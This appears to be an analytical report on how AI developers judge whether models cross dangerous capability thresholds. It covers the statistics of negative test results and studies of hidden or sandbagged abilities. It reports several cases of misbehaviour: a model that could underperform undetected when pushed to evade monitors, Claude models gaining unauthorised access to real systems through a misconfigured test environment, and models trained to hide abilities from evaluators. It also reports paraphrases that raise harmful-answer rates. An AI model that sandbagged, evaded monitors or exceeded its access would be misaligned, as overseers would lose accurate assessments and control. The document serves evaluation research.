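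To test whether Astra reached the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI gave it four prediction tasks, such as forecasting how changes to a protein would affect its function. Astra scored below the preset cutoff on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. But these results are weak evidence for that conclusion. OpenAI said the cutoffs for three of the tasks were difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The results are also only a lower bound on what Astra can do.

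The possibility that Astra sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, on the biology tests adds to the doubt. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag on evaluations without being detected. This isn't evidence that it did so on the biology tests, but it means that a lack of warning signs doesn't prove that it didn't.

OpenAI was more definite about AI self-improvement, saying that Astra "does not reach our High threshold". In one test, the model had to solve 41 real debugging problems from OpenAI's research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. Astra scored 78%, below the score OpenAI considers indicative of High.

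### Anthropic's revisions of August 2026

In its second Risk Report (August 2026), Anthropic again claimed that none of its models had reached the threshold for automated research. According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, with models scoring so close to the maximum that a better model could hardly score higher. Anthropic believed that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed.

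Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk from automated research "low". It is hard to tell whether this was a change from February, when Anthropic called the same risk "very low" in its summary and "low" in part of the detailed discussion. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) described the rating as staying at "low".

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk, the risk that models cause a catastrophe by acting on their own against their developers' intentions. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" as of summer 2025. Anthropic used almost the same words in February 2026, but in August it changed the rating to "low" because of a series of incidents during tests of hacking ability. In three of them, Claude models reached the internet through a misconfigured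 test environment and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating because it was less certain of its arguments, though it thought they probably still supported "very low". Senior staff disagreed about the change. Raising the rating makes sense if it is meant to cover the chance that the argument is mistaken. Suppose analysts put a risk at 1 in 100,000 but see a 10% chance that they missed something and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times their main estimate. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disputed several steps in Anthropic's argument but agreed that this kind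 of doubt would justify "low" even if every step were convincing.

Anthropic also revised a published estimate. From May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging, so people could review the conversations only by going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic had introduced the classifiers as a precaution with Claude Opus 4, so that precaution was incomplete from the start.

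Another model searched the transcripts for Anthropic and flagged 1,197 as high-risk. Nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still changed its February rating from "very low" to "low", and said that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. The Next Web reports that the February assessment had not considered these platforms. The correction concerned the safeguards rather than what the models could do. Anthropic had already been treating its stronger models as above this threshold, and its rating depended on the safeguards working.

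Anthropic had meanwhile rewritten its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The earlier version covered models that could "significantly help" people develop such weapons, and the new one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give relevant groups significant help, but said they did not meet the new definition. Under the old wording, it might have had to say that it could not rule out that they met the threshold.

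Two weeks later Anthropic applied the new definition to Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the model does not cross the threshold, but that Anthropic holds this judgement "with some uncertainty". Experts in weapons defence and biosecurity had planned attacks with the model's help and scored it from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median score was 2, and no expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

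In another, less reassuring exercise, five teams, each with a biologist and a specialist in using language models, planned a defence against an invented crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of plant-disease specialists, and seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task impossible without the model. This suggests that Mythos 5.1 can already make up for much ordinary specialist knowledge, if not for the rare expertise named in the threshold. Anthropic based its conclusion on the model's weaknesses, including a lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgement, and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It also kept the wider biological safeguards it had applied to the previous model, which would give some protection if its conclusion was wrong.

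### What each kind of evidence can support

The companies drew on direct tests, comparisons with earlier models, staff judgement and the absence of incidents. Of these, only direct tests can prove that a model has a capability, as happened when Astra broke into the browser. When a model fails a test, the strength of the evidence that it lacks the capability depends on the test's false-negative rate. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given that rate for these tests.

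A saturated test is weak evidence both for and against a capability. Opus 4.6's score above 0.6 did not prove that the model was as good as an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic was right to look for other evidence. But Anthropic could no longer use that test as evidence that the model fell short of that level. In September, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people. If a company discounts a high score because the test is unrealistic, it should be just as wary of a low score on that test.

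A developer can save work by comparing a new model with an earlier one. In July 2026 Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Claude Opus 5 "very low" because the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which already had that rating, and showed no new worrying behaviour. This is reasonable, but if Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, it was probably wrong about Opus 5 too, so the two ratings are not independent evidence. Within weeks Anthropic had raised its general rating for misalignment risk to "low". Comparison is also risky over a long series of models. Each may be only slightly more capable than the one before, but after ten such steps the latest could be far more capable than the last model anyone tested thoroughly.

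Staff judgement can cover abilities that no test measures. The most useful part of Anthropic's survey may have been the comments. Staff said that Opus 4.6 could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself, and that it didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Unlike a survey answer of "<50%", these comments describe weaknesses that other people can look for in the next model. But individual judgements are unreliable, even from experts. Of the three chemists who assessed Mythos 5.1, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0 out of 4. Employees are also judging their own company's product, which could bias them.

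The absence of incidents is good evidence that a model lacks a capability only if many people have had the chance to use that capability and someone would have noticed if they had succeeded. METR could reasonably give it weight for automated research, because huge numbers of people used Opus 4.6, many had a commercial reason to automate research, and success would have been hard to miss. A lack of incidents would tell us much less about a model's ability to help make biological weapons, because few people try to make them. Developers can also miss incidents on their own systems. thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that the company discovered this only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This kind of evidence also comes too late to justify a release, because it depends on people having used the model.

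### What "very low" and "cannot rule out" leave unstated

Anthropic uses "very low" to describe the risk of a catastrophe, not the probability that a model is above a threshold. In February it gave this rating to the risk from automated research, based on what Opus 4.6 could not do, as it thought the model was below the threshold. It also rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low", adding "but not negligible". There it was treating the same model as above the threshold, and the rating depended on the safeguards.

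Anthropic has not said what range of probabilities "very low" covers. On automated research, it wrote that its staff had no consensus on a specific likelihood of the kind of harm it feared. The range must be fairly wide, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the misalignment risk "very low" while noting that it is higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of another system card, which had listed the misalignment risk as "low" although the detailed section listed it as "very low". Readers could tell how much such a correction mattered if the labels stood for published ranges.

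When a company says it "cannot rule out" a capability, the uncertainty can last for weeks or for more than a year. OpenAI said this about Astra and confirmed the capability 25 days later. Anthropic said much the same about Opus 4 in May 2025. In September 2026, after releasing much stronger models, it still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model had passed that threshold, and it continued to apply the safeguards.

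Anthropic has also responded in different ways to doubts about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. When it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its biological threshold, it added safeguards. With Opus 4.6, it conceded that equivalence to an entry-level researcher was "not as straightforward to rule out" as it had been for past models, but still ruled it out. Anthropic has not said how large a chance of error would have changed its decision.

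## How does a negative test result become a probability?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the chance that a below-threshold claim is wrong. It uses three numbers: the prior, which is the probability before testing that the model is above the threshold; the test's false-negative rate; and its false-positive rate, which is the share of models below the threshold that the test would wrongly find above it.

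### The calculation

Suppose a company's experts give a new model a 20% chance of being above a dangerous capability threshold. Their test misses 30% of the models that are above it and wrongly flags 10% of those below. Among 1,000 such models, the test would miss 60 of the 200 above the threshold and correctly clear 720 of the 800 below it. The company would therefore clear 780 models, 60 of them dangerous, so its claim that any one of them is below the threshold has a 60 in 780, or 7.7%, chance of being wrong.

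In general, if *π* is the prior, *β* the false-negative rate and *α* the false-positive rate:

error probability = *πβ* / [*πβ* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *α*)]

The numerator is the probability that the model is above the threshold and tests negative. The denominator adds the probability that the model is below the threshold and tests negative, which gives the total probability of a negative result.

A negative result from a test that catches 70% of dangerous models lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 7.7%, a modest reduction. With the same prior and false-positive rate, lowering it to 1% would require a false-negative rate of about 3.6%, which means missing about one dangerous model in 28. Lowering it to 0.1% would require a rate of about 0.36%, or about one in 280.

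Odds make the calculation quicker. A 20% prior is odds of 1 to 4. A dangerous model passes the test 30% of the time and a harmless one 90% of the time, so a pass divides the odds of danger by the ratio of these rates, which is three. That gives 1 to 12, or 7.7% again. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this ratio to compare red-teaming campaigns, in which experts try to make a model do something harmful. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure divides the odds of danger by nine. If it would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, perhaps because the scorers count harmless answers as harmful, its failure divides the odds by only 1.5. Readers therefore can't calculate the ratio when a developer reports only how often its attacks succeed against dangerous models.

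To measure a false-negative rate, testers need to run their procedure on a model they already know has the capability (a positive control) and count how often the procedure misses it. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the false-negative rate.

### What zero successes in *n* attempts shows

Testers often know only that the model tried a dangerous task *n* times and never succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no success is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. When *n* is large, the bound is about 3/*n*, so 100 failed attempts give a bound of about 3%. Kaur calculates that zero harmful answers to 520 prompts, the number in the widely used AdvBench benchmark, gives a bound of 0.57%.

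This 95% is a statistical confidence level, not confidence that the model is below the capability threshold. To calculate a false-negative rate from the count, a tester has to know how often a model above the threshold would succeed. If it would succeed once in 20 attempts, it has only a 0.6% chance of failing all 100. That chance rises to 37% if it would succeed once in 100 attempts, and to 90% if once in 1,000. So 100 failures are close to conclusive evidence that the model is below the threshold in the first case, but almost no evidence in the last. To bring the chance of a false negative below 5%, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a success rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000.

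Real attempts are seldom independent. Suppose the 100 attempts were ten at each of ten tasks. A model that has failed a task nine times will probably fail it again, so the tenth failure adds little evidence. Statisticians measure this dependence with a within-task correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if the outcomes of attempts at the same task are no more alike than those at different tasks, and 1 if they are always the same. With *m* attempts per task, *n* attempts provide roughly as much information as *n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 100 attempts are equivalent to 100/5.5, or about 18, independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 3% to about 15%.

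More tries at the same ten tasks would hardly help. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that each task counts as at most 1/*ρ* independent attempts, however often the model tries it. Here *ρ* is 0.5, so the limit is two per task. A million tries at each task would give an effective sample of 20 and a bound of 14%, whereas one try at each of 100 unrelated tasks would give a bound of 3%. Correlations can be higher in practice. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each underlying rule. Results on questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9 for all 30 models tested, so roughly 40 questions gave as much information as one independent question.

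The effective sample size is only a rough guide to these bounds. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) shows that the formula is exact for the uncertainty in an average score, but that the chance of seeing no successes also depends on how ability is spread across tasks. If difficulty varies smoothly from task to task (a beta distribution), the bound for our ten tasks is about 10%. If the model has no chance at most tasks and succeeds about half the time at the rest, the bound is about 15%, even though the correlation is the same. The formula is cautious enough in both cases, but may not be in others.

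Testers also have to count trials rather than messages. In Kaur's terms, an expert who sends a model a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would mean starting from scratch, preferably with a different expert.

### Three ways to miss a capability

Testers can miss a capability because they made too few attempts, used weak elicitation, or chose a test that does not track the ability that matters in the real world. More attempts reduce only the first kind of miss.

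The 30% false-negative rate in the main example might break down as follows. Of every 100 models above the threshold, 10 can do the dangerous thing in the real world but not the test tasks. Another 15 could do the tasks with better tools or prompts, but not with the ones the testers chose. The remaining 75 succeed on average in one attempt out of ten. If the testers allow 25 attempts, about five of those 75 fail every time, which brings the total missed to 30. With 250 attempts, almost none of the 75 fail every time, but the test still misses the other 25. The tenfold increase in attempts lowers the error probability from 7.7% to 6.5%, and more attempts would barely lower it further.

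*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* proves a general version of this. As the number of attempts grows, the share of tasks solved approaches the share on which the procedure has any chance of success. Evaluators generally can't determine that maximum from a limited number of attempts, because a task with a tiny chance of success looks just like one with none.

Elicitation can be weak because testers worded a request badly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a model to paraphrase 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without designing the paraphrases to trick the model being tested. Some paraphrases changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the probability rose from about 1 in 7 million with the original wording to about 1 in 700 with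 the best paraphrase. A tester who sent the original wording 10,000 times would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers, while sending the best paraphrase as many times would have produced about 14.

A test that measures the wrong ability is harder to notice. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 commercial models on hazardous chemical and biological knowledge, resistance to manipulation, and how usable their harmful answers were. Correlations between these scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, so a low score on one was a poor guide to the others. Scoring can also be inaccurate. On a 100-point scale, the automated judge rated the models' resistance about 24 points higher than three human experts did, which made the models look safer, and the harmfulness of their answers about 18 points higher, which made them look more dangerous.

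Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Because those queries came from ordinary users, the comparison doesn't measure how well the benchmarks match real attacks. But Kaur's point holds for any test: without an assumption that connects the test to actual use, a clean result puts no limit on the rate of harm in use.

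A second test helps little if it shares the weaknesses of the first. Running the test from the main example twice would give a false-negative rate of about 25%, not the 9% found by multiplying 30% by 30%, because the same 25 models would pass both times. External reviewers raised a related objection to Google DeepMind's argument that its model lacked the stealth and situational awareness needed to scheme against its developers. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company relied almost entirely on behavioural tests and never argued that this one type of evidence was enough.

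### How many users turn a rare success into a likely one

When a model gets several attempts at a task, as in Meta's ten attempts at each hacking challenge, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *p* is the chance of success on each independent attempt and *k* is the number of attempts. If *p* is 1 in 100,000, testers who make 100 attempts have a 0.1% chance of seeing a success. Users who make a million attempts can expect about ten successes and are almost certain to get at least one. Testers who saw no successes could correctly report a 95% upper bound on *p* of about 3%, but that bound would also allow 30,000 successes in a million attempts.

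Angell and colleagues measured this effect on five small open models, using 313 harmful requests and no special tricks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%.

These experiments measured how often a model's refusals fail, not whether it has a dangerous ability. Rare successes are also more useful to some attackers than to others. A hacker can see at once whether an exploit has opened the target machine, so one success in 100,000 may be enough. A novice with 100,000 recipes for a pathogen, only one of which works, has no easy way to find it. Users' attempts may also be correlated, in which case a million of them are equivalent to far fewer independent ones. On the other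 hand, attackers learn from their failures, which the formula doesn't account for.

### Estimating behaviour too rare to count

Since 2025, researchers have developed several ways of estimating rare behaviour without waiting for it to occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each test query, even when it nearly always refused. They used the ten highest probabilities to fit a curve showing how the highest probability grows with the number of queries, then extended the curve to much larger numbers of queries. Using 100 to 1,000 test queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from a simpler method were too low 72% of the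 time. The researchers assumed that users would send the same kinds of queries as the testers.

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) predict how many tasks a model will solve in many attempts from its results in a few. They fit a beta distribution to the success rates of different tasks, and their predictions matched or beat those of earlier methods for every model and budget they tried. But this distribution gives every task some chance of success, so the method predicts that the model will solve them all given enough attempts, and it can't identify tasks the model would never solve.

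To estimate how often a model gives harmful answers, Angell and colleagues alter its internal activity so that it gives them more often, then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This technique, called importance sampling, matched direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) instead reverses and exaggerates the effect of the training meant to suppress a failure. It measures how the failure rate changes along the way and extrapolates back to the trained model. Of its 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. One of the other four was about an eighth of the true rate. Each batch needed only about 1,000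 labelled answers, plus a larger number of unlabelled ones. The paper tests a single model with 8 billion parameters on short programming tasks, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a frontier model carrying out a long attack.

Reichherzer and colleagues also found that importance sampling can go wrong when a coding failure could take several forms. The altered model sometimes produced the wrong ones, and one estimate was almost 80 times too low. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) investigated this problem, using a billion responses from a very small model to test whether various methods could produce realistic examples of behaviours that occur between once in 10 and once in 100,000 responses. No method was faithful while also taking little work. Prompting took little work but soon stopped improving, and the most faithful method needed so many genuine examples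 of the behaviour that it saved little work.

All these methods require someone to specify the behaviour in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next session will reveal a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. It builds on a 1953 method for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets will belong to a new species. The bound remains valid even if testers check it after every session and stop as soon as it looks good enough, which would invalidate an ordinary bound. On records of real coding sessions, it was also tighter than two bounds based on the older method.

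These techniques get more information from a limited number of attempts, so they mainly reduce misses due to bad luck. In the main example, the test would still miss 25 models even with a perfect estimate of each model's success rate on it.

### Where the prior comes from

Evaluators can't measure the prior directly, but they can base it on the previous model's results, the recent pace of improvement and expert opinion. A long run of earlier models below the threshold is a weak reason for a low prior, because small gains add up from one model to the next. Experts must give their prior before they see the test results. Otherwise the low score will influence their prior, and evaluators will count it twice when they apply Bayes' theorem.

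The prior matters as much as the quality of the test. With a false-positive rate of 10%:

| Prior | Error probability if the test misses 30% | False-negative rate needed for 1% error | False-negative rate needed for 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | 17% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 3.6% | 0.36% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.9% | 0.09% |

Suppose three experts hold these three priors. Better testing will reduce all their error probabilities, but the most worried expert's odds will stay 19 times the least worried expert's after any result, as long as the experts agree on how reliable the test is. The company could average the priors to 25%, which gives an error probability of 10%, but then a reader would not learn that one expert's error probability is 25%.

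It is often more useful to work backwards and ask how high the prior could be before the claim became too uncertain. If the company will accept a 1% error probability, the test in the main example is good enough only for a prior of about 3% or less. All three experts can then agree that it is inadequate, and they needn't settle their dispute. If the company will accept 10%, the highest workable prior is 25%, so the experts only have to decide which side of 25% the truth lies on. (How much error is acceptable depends on the severity of the harm.)

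Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a more formal method called conservative Bayesian inference, described in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025). The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the worst answer that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a model succeeds in at most 1 in 1,000 attempts at some test tasks, and has no further opinion. The model then fails 100 independent attempts, and the assessor wants to know how likely it is that its success rate is no higher than 3%. In the worst case, the other 20% of the assessor's belief is in a rate just above 3%, because that is the unacceptable rate most likely to produce 100 straight failures. Bayes' theorem then gives 98.7%, and any other prior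 that fits the assessor's opinion gives at least as much. Unlike the 95% in the usual bound, this figure is a probability that the claim is true, although it applies only to the test tasks.

The starting belief still needs evidence behind it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in a system, and who doubts that the tests are independent, can eventually become less confident as good results accumulate. This can happen because a long run without failures is expected from a reliable system, but also from an unreliable one whose failures come in long clusters that haven't started yet. Similarly, if a model might be sandbagging, its hundredth failure at a dangerous task adds little evidence beyond the first.

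In addition, no single prior is cautious for every claim, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows for autonomous vehicles. For example, an assessor who chose a prior that is pessimistic about the average failure rate might overestimate the chance of having no failures at all. A company would therefore have to repeat the worst-case calculation for each claim it makes about a model.

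## How often does elicitation fail to find a capability that is there?

To measure elicitation's false-negative rate, researchers need models that have a known ability but don't show it by default, and evaluators who don't know which models those are. Nobody knows everything an ordinary model can do, so researchers train models not to show an ability they are known to have.

Most of these studies report how much of the ability the evaluators recovered, and an average recovery of 75% is not the same as a false-negative rate of 25%. Suppose a model answers 25% of questions correctly while hiding its ability and 85% while showing it. Evaluators who get it to 70% have recovered 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75%. That is enough to detect the capability if safeguards are triggered at a score of 60%, but not if they are triggered at 80%.

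### Models that need a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, and to perform like a much weaker model otherwise. They could confirm with the password that the ability was still there, and then tried to recover it without the password.

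Fine-tuning (further training) on correct examples worked best. In coding and mathematics, a single worked example was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the task was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, fine-tuning on reference answers never recovered the model's full ability.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on examples from a weaker model did better than that model but often stayed far below their full ability, however many examples they had. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens a test Anthropic ran on Claude 3, which looked for weapons and hacking abilities by fine-tuning on examples from an earlier Claude.

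Evaluators without good examples can try reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and learns from the ones that earn a reward. This recovered most of the ability in coding and explaining errors. It recovered less in mathematics, where the model's default answers were so poor that few earned a reward.

Later models resisted reinforcement learning more strongly. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) planted hidden abilities in a 14-billion-parameter model. On coding problems, it passed about 65% of test cases when showing its ability and about 20% when hiding it. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the ability in a weakly trained version but hardly any in a strongly trained one, so an evaluator who relied on it would have missed the ability in the strongly trained version. Fine-tuning on correct examples restored the ability in both versions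 within about 100 training steps.

### Why a method has no fixed miss rate

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on password-locked models and on "circuit-broken" ones, which had extra training to resist elicitation. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that in this study both prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Steering, which directly adjusts a model's internal activity, failed.

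In August 2026, Le and colleagues ran their own comparison, using school science questions to test eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their new method, grafting, sets part of a model's internal activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly.

| Method | Share of the hidden ability recovered, lowest to highest model average |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 90% to 103% |
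| Grafting | 94% to 101% |
| Setting the same activity to zero | 6% to 101% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 0% to 3% |

(A figure above 100% means that the model did better than it had with the password.)

Grafting looks as good as fine-tuning here, but the researchers used the password to find out what honest activity looked like, and a real evaluator would not have the password. In a test on hazardous knowledge, a version of grafting that didn't use the password recovered only about 28%. Grafting also did worse on code from a general-purpose model, recovering 39%, compared with 92% or more from three models that specialised in code.

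On circuit-broken models that Le and colleagues built themselves, none of the methods, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19%. The password brought back nearly all of the ability, so it was still there. On the circuit-broken model released with *The Elicitation Game*, grafting appeared to recover 89% when the researchers scored only the choice of answer. But much of the text the grafted model wrote was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

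Fine-tuning also did badly in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026). On two password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game*, two forms of fine-tuning gave average scores between 18% and 39%, while putting five worked examples in the prompt gave 51% and 58%. This ranking is the reverse of what the earlier studies would suggest, perhaps because the models and training settings differed.

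Results also varied between models and between runs. When Niyigaba and colleagues instructed models to underperform, five worked examples raised one model's general knowledge score by 46 points and lowered another's by 9. In five repeats of full fine-tuning on one model, the average score on science questions was 77%, give or take 32 points, so evaluators who each ran the procedure once could have reached very different conclusions. A false-negative rate therefore applies only to the whole procedure that was tested, including the examples, settings and number of repeats. A company can't assume that a paper's rate applies to its own evaluation because both used a method of the same name.

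### A blind test

In all these comparisons, the researchers knew which models had hidden capabilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) withheld this information from the evaluators in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, split into a red team and a blue team. For each game, the red team prepared five models: two that underperformed unless given a password, and three that were harmless. The blue team had to identify the underperforming models and the tasks affected. The tasks in the final game included hard science questions, coding, hacking exercises and noughts and crosses.

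The teams played a trial game and then a harder final game with five new models. The final game had two phases, and the blue team was allowed to train the models only in the second.

| Round | Time allowed | Underperforming models missed | Harmless models wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game | 40 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final game, phase one | 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
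| Final game, phase two | 80 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

In phase one, the blue team mostly read the models' answers and tried different prompts. It concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar was underperforming on most of the tasks, but its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. The team put a 95% probability on Yew sandbagging, but Yew was a copy of a model the team already had as a harmless reference, disguised to look larger. The red team had also given some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which made harmless models look suspicious. Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, correctly flagged Cedar, but the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

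In phase two, the blue team fine-tuned Cedar on one correct example of a task, saw its score jump, and identified it as underperforming. But the team cleared Oak, which it had suspected in phase one. Oak underperformed only on the hacking exercises, and the team had run out of time to train models on those. After the game, the researchers found that training Oak on one example would have raised its score by about 35 points.

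A company making a below-threshold claim cares most about how often a cleared model is in fact dangerous. In phase one, the blue team cleared one model, which was underperforming. In phase two, it cleared two, one of which was underperforming. Two of the five models in the full set were underperforming, so in neither phase was clearance evidence that a model wasn't underperforming.

Taylor and colleagues got every underperforming model to perform fully by fine-tuning it on one correct example of the same task. This was less useful for identifying which models had been holding back, because it also raised the scores of some that hadn't. But an accurate score is enough for a capability threshold, so evaluators don't need to prove that the earlier low score was deliberate.

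### What so few models can show

The auditing games used ten models, and Taylor and colleagues say that with so few models and a single blue team, they can offer no statistical guarantees. Only four of the ten models had anything to find, so the false-negative rate must be estimated from those four. The blue team missed one of two in the trial game and one of two in the final game, whichever phase of the final game we count. The 90% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 10% to 90%.

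This range is too wide to be useful. In the previous section's main example, the experts gave a model a 20% chance of being above the threshold, and the test wrongly flagged 10% of harmless models. A pass would lower that 20% chance to 2.7% if the test misses 10% of dangerous models, but would leave it unchanged if the test misses 90%.

A perfect record would not help much either. If evaluators find the ability in all *n* models that have it, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. That bound is 53% for four models and about 26% for ten. In the same example, a 26% miss rate would still allow an error probability of up to 6.7%.

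To reach an error probability of 1% in that example, the company needed a miss rate of about 3.6%. Evaluators would have to find the ability in 82 models out of 82 to show this at a 95% confidence level, or in all but one of about 130. For an error probability of 0.1%, they would need a perfect record on about 830. (The stricter industrial reliability grades would demand larger samples still.)

These figures assume that the models are independent samples, but models that hide an ability in the same way will probably yield to the same methods. Le and colleagues used fine-tuning to recover at least 90% from each of their eleven password-locked models, but at most 19% when they changed the kind of lock. Suppose researchers made 100 models, ten with each of ten kinds of lock, and outcomes within each kind had a correlation of 0.9. By the formula for effective sample size, the 100 models would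 count as about 11 independent ones. If elicitation succeeded on all 100, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 24%, instead of 3% for 100 independent models.

### From planted abilities to natural ones

Even a precise miss rate for planted abilities might not apply to natural ones, because planted abilities are probably easier to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues first made their models good at a task and then hid the ability, which may have left it easier to recover than an ability that a model happens not to show. In an experiment with very small models, they needed two to four times as many examples when the ability had been hidden from the start of training. Real models may also hide abilities in response to more complicated features of the situation than a password. When Le and colleagues applied what they had learned from models instructed to underperform to password-locked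 models, they recovered about 0%.

Planted sandbagging may be harder to detect than sandbagging a model chooses itself. The red team in the auditing games trained its models to underperform without thinking about it, whereas a present-day model that decided to sandbag might have to work out its plan in written reasoning, where a monitor could catch it. The games may therefore understate how often evaluators would detect sandbagging in today's models, even if planted studies overstate how well evaluators can recover the hidden ability.

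A second difference is that the tasks had clear answers. Fine-tuning on a correct example works only if somebody can supply one. That is easy for a science quiz, hard for a months-long plan to develop a new pathogen, and perhaps impossible for an ability that no human expert has. Evaluators might use examples from safer or easier tasks instead. This worked for Cedar, which improved on several tasks after training on one. But Oak's hacking score hardly moved after training on other tasks, and evaluators of dangerous capabilities have to worry about exactly this kind of selectively hidden ability.

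Results also look better when researchers choose or refine a method after learning the answer. The researchers found after the game that one example would have exposed Oak, but by then they knew that Oak was underperforming and on which task. During the game, the same team had the same permission to train models but ran out of time. Taylor and colleagues warn that success of this kind is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won.

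Password-locked models only test whether evaluators can find an ability that the right prompt would reveal. They don't show how often evaluators miss what a model could do with better tools or extensive further training. The best evidence on that comes from cases where people later got better performance from an ordinary model than its evaluators had.

### Sandbagging and awareness of being tested

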